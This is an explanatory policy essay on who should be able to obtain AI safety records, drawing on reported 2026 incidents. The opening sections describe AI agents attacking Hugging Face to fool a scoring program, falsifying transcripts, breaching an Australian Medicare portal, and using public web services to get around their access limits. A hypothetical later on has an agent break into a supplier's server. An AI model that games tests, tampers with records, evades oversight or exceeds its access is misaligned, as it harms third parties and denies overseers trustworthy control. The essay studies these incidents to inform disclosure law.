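The investigation produced information that OpenAI's account did not emphasize. OpenAI called the agents' online search for answers a primary driver of the incident, though it also described their interest in how the test was scored. METR concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

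METR also got better records by pointing out in its drafts what was missing. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited METR back twice and eventually supplied a much broader set.

Six days were too few for three people to read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it would have struggled to tell if the model was misleading it. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. METR found no larger tampering but could not rule it out. Access to a developer's complete logs may therefore not be enough if the AI system under investigation could alter them.

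METR says several redactions protect OpenAI's intellectual property. It also left out some search terms because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected to the incident. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI made no other redactions important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is useful because it tells readers whether the missing material matters without revealing it.

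The arrangement's main weakness is that it depended on OpenAI's consent, whereas an official plane crash investigator in the United States doesn't need the airline's. METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected how it drafted and redacted the report, although it stands by its findings. METR also had no authority to examine how well OpenAI had investigated itself. OpenAI covered that in its own report, which METR neither saw before publication nor checked.

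### The Medicare portal: where 97 days went

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on official emails and text messages. It shows that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, 29 days later, on September 10. The government then took 14 days to announce the breach. The email had gone to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later, and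 the prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it during a visit to the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*). Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He had the better argument, because although a company should check its facts before alarming a government, the notice OpenAI eventually sent was only five paragraphs long. Services Australia confirmed on September 15 that the weakness was real, so the agency had been running a vulnerable website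 the whole time OpenAI was preparing its account.

Australia's parliament then obtained more information. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee in October. On November 23 the government released almost 100 pages of correspondence at a senator's request. The correspondence showed that both the government and OpenAI had delayed, and that officials had worried the company might announce the breach before the government was ready. It consists of messages about the incident, not the agent's own transcript.

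### Searching the open web

In late August two researchers found that AI agents had been posting on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. Their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's systems, so they relied on the posts, the account names and server logs. Many of the names referred to OpenAI, and the logs showed that much of the traffic came from a cloud service OpenAI uses.

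Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity weeks before the researchers published. According to Fortune (2026), the posting stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the wiki. OpenAI, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, explained that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning AI behavior its developers did not intend, as a research question to discuss in publications. It handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because that had harmed other companies.

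TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* criticizes OpenAI for publishing only a general warning that its new model sometimes tried to evade oversight, and withholding a specific case it knew about. The criticism is fair because a general warning would not have told the wiki's volunteers who was filling their site with posts. But TNW goes too far in claiming that automated detection had never caught one of these breakouts, since an automated alert started OpenAI's investigation on July 19.

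*Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six independent investigations soon found agents using more than ten other websites, though it notes that this behavior did not amount to hacking. A second Fortune article (2026) describes how agents' requests, recorded in a public log at Vanderbilt University, revealed a bystander's access key for a government data service. No procedure existed for warning the key's owner.

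The research lab Transluce traced agent activity back furthest, by studying urlquery.net, a security service that visits a web address for a user and keeps a public record of the scan. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their own internet access. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The researchers found evidence of agent activity from March 6, two months before the earliest incident then known, and possible signs from November 2025. They also published their data, so others can check it.

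The data is weaker evidence of who was responsible. Cable and colleagues could connect only some of the activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. Public traces also don't cover activity on private systems. The scans revealed a failed attempt to hack the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare within days of the Medicare breach, but the Medicare breach itself was not among the three hacking attempts that Transluce reported. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more failed attempts and found no sign that the agents had obtained non-public information.

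### What developers found when they looked

Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission led to many of the later discoveries. Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own evaluation runs afterward, according to TNW, and disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe one in which a Claude model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its past runs, and by October 16 it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to a Fortune article that month.

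Outsiders could hardly have found most of these cases, because the evidence was in the developers' own files. For the same reason, they can't easily tell whether an audit missed something or a company left out an embarrassing case. These reviews also depended on old records. To find the Medicare breach, OpenAI needed data up to 54 days old, which a 30-day deletion rule could have erased.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests, so it did not have to ask a developer for the logs. Agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs. A government tester can therefore publish evidence that a developer might prefer to withhold, but it sees only what happens in its own tests.

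### Did anyone have to report?

American regulators and courts became involved later. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack. The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic 85 days after OpenAI's admission, and California sued OpenAI 118 days after it, as the Los Angeles Times reported. These actions did not reveal the incident, but they could give investigators access to what METR could not examine, including the agents' activity after July 13 and OpenAI's handling of the early signs.

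In July Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, said in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that the public was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" to find out what had happened. California law supports that description. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury, so it would not cover the wiki posts or, very probably, the Medicare breach. The Hugging Face attack is the strongest candidate, under the category for models that deceive their developer, because the agents evaded controls and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and, as METR found, rarely reasoned about deceiving people. If OpenAI did have to report the attack, the deadline was about August 4, two weeks after it disclosed the incident publicly. The report would be confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI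 filed one.

The European duty to report serious incidents was also in force in July, though not yet enforceable. OpenAI could argue that the duty didn't cover an internal research model it never meant to release. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and its government now plans one for 2027. Such gaps are common. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

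A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have only partly shortened the Medicare delay. If the breach had qualified as a reportable incident and the deadlines had run from August 12, California's 15-day limit would have required a report 14 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, and New York's 72-hour limit would have required one 26 days before. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the breach, and both reports would have gone to state offices in the United States instead of the agency with the vulnerable website.

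## Choosing the threshold, the reviewer and the safeguards for AI safety records

With a legal right of access to safety records, what outsiders learn about AI incidents would depend less on luck than it did in 2026. The law's drafters would have to decide what a requester must show and who reviews the request. A review that protects users and security secrets also delays people with good reasons to ask.

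### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a request is valid with probability p, where "valid" means the requester is entitled to the record and will use it as the law allows. Disclosure brings a benefit B if the request is valid and does harm H if it isn't. A review costs R. It stops a share d of invalid requests and a share e of valid ones.

For the average request, the review prevents harm worth (1 − p)dH. It also sacrifices benefits worth peB and costs R to carry out, so it pays when

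(1 − p)dH > peB + R

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real disclosure law, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let p = 0.9, B = 10, d = 0.8, e = 0.05 and R = 1. The right side is 0.45 + 1 = 1.45. The review is worthwhile if an invalid disclosure does harm of 50, which makes the left side 4, but not if the harm is 5, which makes the left side 0.4. The two sides are equal at a harm of about 18.

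An old evaluation score might fall below that line, while a user's conversation or an unpatched security flaw might be far above it. A single threshold for all AI records would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. With these numbers, releasing records without review is worse than releasing nothing if the harm exceeds 90. Above about 378, even reviewed disclosure does more harm than good. Disclosure then makes sense only if the law can reduce the harm itself, for instance by letting people read a record without taking a copy.

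The model's main limit is that it treats p as fixed, although an easier threshold attracts worse requests. If relaxing a rule cut the share of valid requests from 90% to 60%, review would be worthwhile even at a harm of 5, because it would prevent harm worth 1.6 at a cost of 1.3. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that requests under an easier rule will be as sound as those under the old one.

Delay also reduces the benefit of review, and it can matter more than the reviewer's salary. At a harm of 50, the review in this example produces a net gain of 2.55, but if waiting made each approved record 30% less useful, the loss would be slightly more than that. The formula also adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people. A user whose medical questions become public benefits no more than anyone else from what the records reveal, which is a reason to give that user a say even where the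 total favors disclosure.

### Who may ask, and what they must show

A law can open records to anyone, as the Freedom of Information Act does, or only to people with a particular stake or qualification. Open eligibility keeps officials from favoring friendly requesters, and it includes people no drafter would think to list, such as the two researchers who found AI agents on a German wiki. It also gives rivals and thieves access, so it suits records that would do little harm no matter who obtained them. For more sensitive records, the law could limit access to independent researchers, auditors, regulators and people hurt by an incident.

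The threshold for access needn't exclude companies altogether. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google must share anonymized search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google requires applicants to have at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU. They must also have served the EU for two years or, if younger, have raised more than €50 million. Such tests are easy to check, though they favor established firms. A rival AI developer has a weaker claim to safety records, because it usually needs a prompt warning about a flaw more than it needs the records.

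Once someone is eligible, the threshold determines what she must show. A sworn belief is the easiest standard to meet, and under the TRAIN Act the belief would not have to be reasonable. Requiring specific facts, such as a server record of an agent's visit, discourages guesswork and puts little burden on a real victim. The strictest standard requires evidence for every element of a legal claim, as New Jersey's *Dendrite* test does before a court identifies an anonymous critic. That is appropriate when disclosure would expose a person, but someone who needs the record to find out whether she has a claim could not meet it.

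Most safety records call for an intermediate threshold. The requester would identify the incident or risk and explain why she needs the record and why public material isn't enough. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, already expects researchers to try public data first, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

Even this standard is hard to meet if outsiders don't know what records exist. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires large online platforms to publish catalogs of data that researchers may request, though they may also ask for data that isn't listed. AI developers could publish a similar catalog of their logs, tests and investigations, stating how long they keep each kind without disclosing the contents. There should be rules on how detailed the catalogs must be, though. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful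 Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the researcher Katrin Weller, in a keynote, found the platforms' catalogs highly superficial so far.

### Who reviews the request

A court clerk is cheap and fast but stops almost no invalid requests, because the clerk can't tell a false declaration from a true one. Agency staff know their subject and can process large volumes, as SEC staff do when screening tips. They are less reliable when the request comes from their own agency or when the records would embarrass it. A judge is independent, can hear constitutional objections and can punish disobedience, but costs more and takes longer.

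An independent access office is a middle option between having an agency review requests and having a judge do it. The office could learn the technology, see patterns across requests and decide routine cases without a lawsuit. To be independent, it would need its own budget, and its staff couldn't work for the developers or the agency seeking the records.

The model gives a rough estimate of when a judge is worth the extra expense. Suppose a judge stops 90% of invalid requests and costs 3, while the office stops 80% and costs 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the judge is the better choice only when the harm from an invalid disclosure exceeds 200. That supports sending requests to the access office by default, with a right to appeal to a judge. A judge should decide before any disclosure that would unmask an anonymous speaker or a whistleblower.

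The reviewer also needs a rule for cases where evidence is missing, as it was in the dispute over the subpoena to Twitter. The requester should bear the burden of proof, except for facts that only the developer can know.

### Notice, deadlines and cost

Affected third parties can object only if somebody tells them in time. The law could let the respondent decide whether to notify them, require it to do so, or assign the task to the reviewer. The respondent usually has the addresses, so it should send the notice, and disclosure should wait until it has. In the film producer's 2025 case in Washington, the judge gave the subscriber at least 21 business days. The Cox subscribers also received notice, but 28 of them lost their anonymity before any judge ruled. A simple written objection should therefore also pause disclosure until someone neutral has read it.

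Notifying each user is impractical if a request covers a million conversations. The developer could instead remove the names before handing over the conversations, or the reviewer could appoint a lawyer to argue for the users. Investigators sometimes need secrecy, but they should have to justify it to a judge and accept an end date, as the government now must when the recipient of a national security letter challenges a gag order.

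A law can require a response "expeditiously" or within a fixed number of days. The flexible standard allows for a difficult search, while a fixed deadline gives the requester something to enforce. Even so, federal agencies often miss their freedom of information deadlines. An AI law should set separate deadlines for the reviewer and the developer, with extensions only for stated reasons.

A law on access to AI safety records should also require the developer to preserve the records as soon as it learns of the request. Under the EU procedure, the regulator has 80 working days, or at least 16 weeks, to decide on an application. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days could destroy them long before the decision without breaking any rule.

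Someone also has to pay for the search. Charging the requester discourages speculative requests but shuts out poor claimants. Charging the developer encourages it to keep orderly records but lets requesters impose costs on it freely. Public funding avoids both problems but creates a backlog when the budget is short. The TRAIN Act doesn't settle who pays. A reasonable compromise would make public records and small individual requests free and charge commercial requesters the additional cost of supplying the data. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* reports that the European Commission proposed prices on that basis for Google's search data, along with audits of the recipients. Google also offers applicants a free sample of 1,000 rows before they buy. A sample could save AI researchers from applying for useless records.

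### Use limits and penalties

A sworn promise is the simplest way to limit how someone uses records, but it is the hardest to enforce. A court order can be more precise, like the one that restricts the publisher Shueisha. Physical or technical limits are the strongest, because a person can't pass on a file she could never copy. They also slow research, so they should be reserved for records whose release would do serious harm.

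Drafters should list the permitted uses, including showing the record to a lawyer, a court or a regulator. The TRAIN Act's confidentiality clause doesn't do this. Drafters should also let the recipient report a crime or a serious danger that she discovers in the file.

Penalties can be fines, legal costs, compensation or the loss of future access. Compensation helps the victim, but people whose identities become public often struggle to prove a financial loss. A fixed minimum sum for each person exposed would therefore deter more than a right to sue for actual damages. Losing access is a serious threat to professional researchers, but it would not deter someone who wanted only one name. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator can end a researcher's access after letting them respond.

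Harsh penalties for honest mistakes would drive careful people away. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal safe harbors for outside evaluators, and the same protection could cover a researcher who promptly reports an accidental disclosure. Developers need penalties too, or refusing a request will cost them less than searching for the records. A daily fine for unjustified delay would give them a reason to answer, as long as the fine stopped while a reviewer considered a genuine objection.

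### Withdrawn requests and public statistics

The Department of Homeland Security has repeatedly withdrawn demands before a judge ruled on them. Allowing this ends disputes at little expense, but it lets an agency keep making such demands unchecked. A law could instead require a requester who withdraws after an objection to pay the other side's costs and to get the reviewer's permission before making a substantially similar request. That would give every target protection like the FTC's promise to Media Matters.

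The law could also let the access office publish a decision on the legal question after a demand is withdrawn, which a federal court generally couldn't do. A fixed payment to the target would help too, since a claim for money can keep a case from becoming moot after the withdrawal.

Public statistics would show whether any of these rules work. Publishing nothing protects investigations but can hide misuse, as happened with national security letters. Annual totals reveal little about investigations, but they don't show how many people each demand affects. For most requests, the best option is to publish an entry for each one that lists the type of requester, the kind of record, the number of people affected, the time taken and the result, and to delay publication while an investigation is active.

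Irish public bodies already come close to this. Coimisiún na Meán's *FOI Disclosure Log Q3 2025* (2026) summarises each freedom of information request to the regulator and lists the type of requester and the decision. In the Irish-language version, Coimisiún na Meán (2026) recorded that a journalist had asked for everything about its April 2025 meeting with OpenAI and received part of it 36 days later. Such a log shows which types of requester use the law and how often officials refuse them, without naming them.

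### Four tiers of access

These choices are easier if the law allows tiered access instead of all-or-nothing disclosure. Under tiered access, different people see different versions of the same record, with stricter checks for more dangerous material. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already has an equivalent of each tier.

| Tier | Who sees the record | AI safety records it suits | Who checks first | Equivalent in the Digital Services Act |
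|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Incident summaries, most evaluation scores, the catalog of records | Nobody, apart from the removal of listed secrets | Published risk assessments and audits |
| Vetted researcher | Approved researchers | Logs without names, detailed test results | An access office | Access to non-public data under Article 40(4) |
| Regulator or auditor | Officials and auditors with a legal duty to check | Complete logs and internal investigations | The agency, then a judge if the developer objects | Regulators' data requests and yearly outside audits |
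| Secure inspection | Approved people from any of these groups | Unpatched flaws, safeguard details, model weights | The access office or a judge | A "secure processing environment" |

The public summary does the most good per dollar because one document can inform thousands of people, but it has to be usable. Platforms publish their risk assessments and audits every year, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool to help people find information in them. A standard form for AI incidents, with the same questions in the same order, would avoid much of that work.

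Vetted researchers can look for patterns that a summary would omit. They need detail but rarely names, and they can wait a few weeks. Regulators and auditors may need the whole record, because they have to check whether the developer left anything out. Their access shouldn't depend on the developer's redactions, as the Illinois attorney general's access to audit reports does.

People from the other tiers can use secure inspection to read a record when giving them a copy would be too dangerous. Under the Commission's regulation, the operator of a secure environment must give each researcher an individual login, limit her to the approved data, keep a record of what she does and supply enough computing power for the project. Without the last condition, a developer could grant access that is too slow to use. METR's staff faced a related danger during their six days at OpenAI, where they had to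 rely on one of OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts. An inspection law should let visitors bring their own tools.

### How researchers get data under Article 40

Article 40(4) covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, and the Commission's regulation set out the following procedure:

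1. Researchers apply through a central website, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country always makes the decision.
2. They must show that they belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and need the data they ask for. The project must study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public security or children, or the measures against them. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
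3. Within 80 working days, the regulator either refuses and explains why, or sends the company a "reasoned request". This is an order that specifies the data, the dates and the conditions of access.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information. It must propose an alternative.
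5. The regulator decides on the changes within another 15 days. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part.

If everyone took all the time allowed, including 65 working days for mediation, the process would last about eight months. A company could also go to court. In Ireland it would use the appeal routes in the Broadcasting Act, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq.

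The best feature of this design is its treatment of trade secrets. Under the Commission's regulation, commercial considerations should lead to safer means of access, such as a secure room, rather than automatic refusal. Under *Critical Mass*, American officials can much more easily refuse requests for material that companies volunteered. Article 40 does less for affected third parties, since it relies on the regulator's assessment and data protection law instead of providing for individual notice to users.

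### Eleven months without an approval

The application website opened on October 28, 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The next day, a Commission official said that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Weller told her audience that regulators still hadn't approved anyone.

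AlgorithmWatch applied in the first week for data on whether Google's AI-written answers stop people from visiting other websites. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the group as already using vetted access, but Weller's statement came 12 days after that article, so the group had probably only applied.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don't succeed* why their request for data was refused. They and a colleague applied on the opening day for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They worked at two Dutch universities and applied through the Dutch regulator, whose opinion turned out not to bind the Irish one. On February 19, 2026, they learned that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they were researchers, because their documents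 weren't in an official language of the authority that decided the case.

The two applicants blame themselves for much of this. They had treated the application like a request for research funding, when it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers, security staff and data protection officers. They also defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data. But they were experienced and had taken part in a pilot for this procedure, and they still misjudged it. This suggests that the burden of proof is too heavy or that the instructions came too late, since the Irish guidance appeared after they had applied.

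The work is also concentrated in one office. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides requests for 15 of the 25 services covered in 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

If regulators continued to approve no one, the review would block every request, valid or not. In the earlier example with a harm of 50, that would prevent harm worth 5 but cause a loss of 10. It's too early to assume this outcome, because many applications are pending and a regulator has reason to be careful with the first few. Still, an AI access law could avoid some of the delay. The reviewer could approve a university's security arrangements once instead of in every application, let applicants supply a missing document within a week, and publish sample applications before opening the process.

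Letting companies do the vetting is no better. Researchers who want data that is already public apply directly to the platform. X rejected about three quarters of these applications and TikTok approved about three quarters, according to conference notes on Snurblog. The applications may have differed, but the gap is hard to explain unless X was also less willing to share data. The Weizenbaum Institute found that researchers faced inconsistent forms, stalling and poor data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in a decision that covered its treatment of researchers.

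The public record is also incomplete, because the official website must include an overview of every reasoned request but not of every refusal. Until regulators report refusals in a standard form, outsiders will have to rely on researchers who are willing to describe being refused.

Article 40 will soon apply to an AI developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then ask how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the ordinary chat function as a "related system", but the Commission hasn't decided. Article 40 probably won't cover the logs of an internal research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, because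 such a model is further from the designated service.

### Open access, a judge every time, or tighter secrecy

Some critics would object to this vetting. *Data Access for Researchers*, from CELE, an Argentine center that studies freedom of expression, argues that the EU rules burden applicants and give regulators wide discretion. Officials can use that discretion to favor established universities over journalists, small organizations and people who criticize the government. Open publication also lets anyone check the work, and independent researchers exposed several of the 2026 incidents without needing approval.

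This is a strong argument for making the public tier as large as possible. Under the model, no review is needed where an invalid disclosure would do little harm, and lawmakers should require a justification for keeping such records secret. The argument is much weaker for complete logs, because the people who bear the risk include users who never agreed to it. Removing their names doesn't always protect them, since a detailed request in the log can identify the user who wrote it.

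The right to reach a judge quickly is essential, but a hearing isn't needed in every case. Most of the abuses in this field support involving a judge every time. A judge would probably have stopped Wal-Mart's subpoena and the customs summonses for critics' names, and has less reason than an agency to care who wins. But a judge who hears only from the requester may miss a mistake that notice would reveal, as in Sarah Ward's case. And if 100,000 authors asked about their books, individual hearings would take up so much court time that people with urgent claims would have to wait.

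Security specialists may fear both approaches, because no one can make a leaked flaw secret again. Officials can also mishandle records. On January 28, 2026, a US congressional committee published the Commission's decision against X with inconsistent redactions (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The risk also grows as more people hold copies. If each of 20 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking a file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

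Security concerns justify limiting the number of copies of a record and delaying its publication until the developer has fixed any flaw it reveals. They don't justify excluding all outsiders, because outsiders also find flaws. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks" that defeat a model's restrictions across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. A developer that wants to withhold a record on security grounds should therefore have to identify the danger, say how long it will last and offer a safer way to inspect the record.

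### One incident log, four requesters

Suppose a small business asks an AI agent to collect its missing invoices. The agent can't download one from a supplier's website, so it guesses a password, enters the supplier's file server and copies 300 customer records. The developer's monitoring misses this, and an employee discovers it weeks later. The log contains the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, its commands and the copied records. The attached case file names two employees and describes the gap in monitoring, which the developer hasn't yet closed.

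If a journalist, the supplier, a university researcher and a regulator all asked for the log, each would get a different version under the tiered system.

| Part of the file | Journalist | Supplier | Researcher | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, harm and repairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commands on the supplier's server | A short description | All of them | All, without passwords or addresses | All of them |
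| Copied customer records | The number | All of them | No | Only those it needs to verify the harm |
| User's request and identity | No | Only after notice and review | The request, without identifying details | Yes, with a use limit |
| Agent's written reasoning | A summary of the cause | Passages about the supplier | Yes, in a secure room | Yes |
| Gap in monitoring | After the repair, in general terms | No | After the repair | Yes, by secure inspection |
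| Employees' names | No | No | No | If it explains why it needs them |

The journalist doesn't have to show anything. The developer must publish a summary within a fixed time, under its own name, and say what it left out and whether the omission affects the conclusions. The journalist may reasonably distrust a summary written by the company at fault, so the regulator should check it against the log and correct it if necessary. She can ask for more once the developer has closed the gap in monitoring. She can also interview the supplier, which remains free to describe what happened on its own server.

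The developer should send the supplier the commands and the list of copied records, unasked, as soon as it knows whose server it was. If the supplier hears of the break-in some other way, it should only have to prove that it runs the server to get them. These disclosures need no prior review, because the information concerns the supplier's own system and delay could leave its customers exposed. Before releasing the user's name, however, the access office should hear from him, since he asked only for invoices and may have done nothing wrong. It should also require the supplier to explain why it needs his name as well as the developer's.

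The researcher wants 500 logs to learn when agents respond to an obstacle by breaking in, since one log is of limited use to her. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into how the developer built the system, the circumstances of the task, and the agent's errors in understanding or deciding. She can't distinguish these causes using the commands alone, so she also needs the agent's written reasoning and information about its tools. The access office checks her project and her university's security, and she works in a secure room. Before she takes her results out, a reviewer may remove names and unpatched flaws but not conclusions that embarrass the developer. She must also promise not to identify the people in the logs, because news reports could make some of them easy to recognize.

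The regulator can demand the whole file on its own authority, with a written explanation of the violation it suspects or the safety question it is studying. The developer must preserve everything immediately and has a short, fixed period to take any objection to a judge. It can't withhold the commands while the court considers a dispute over the user's identity. Until the developer closes the gap in monitoring, inspectors read the part of the file describing it on the developer's premises and take away only their notes. If the regulator withdraws the demand after an objection, it needs the access office's permission to send a similar one, and the withdrawal appears in the public statistics.
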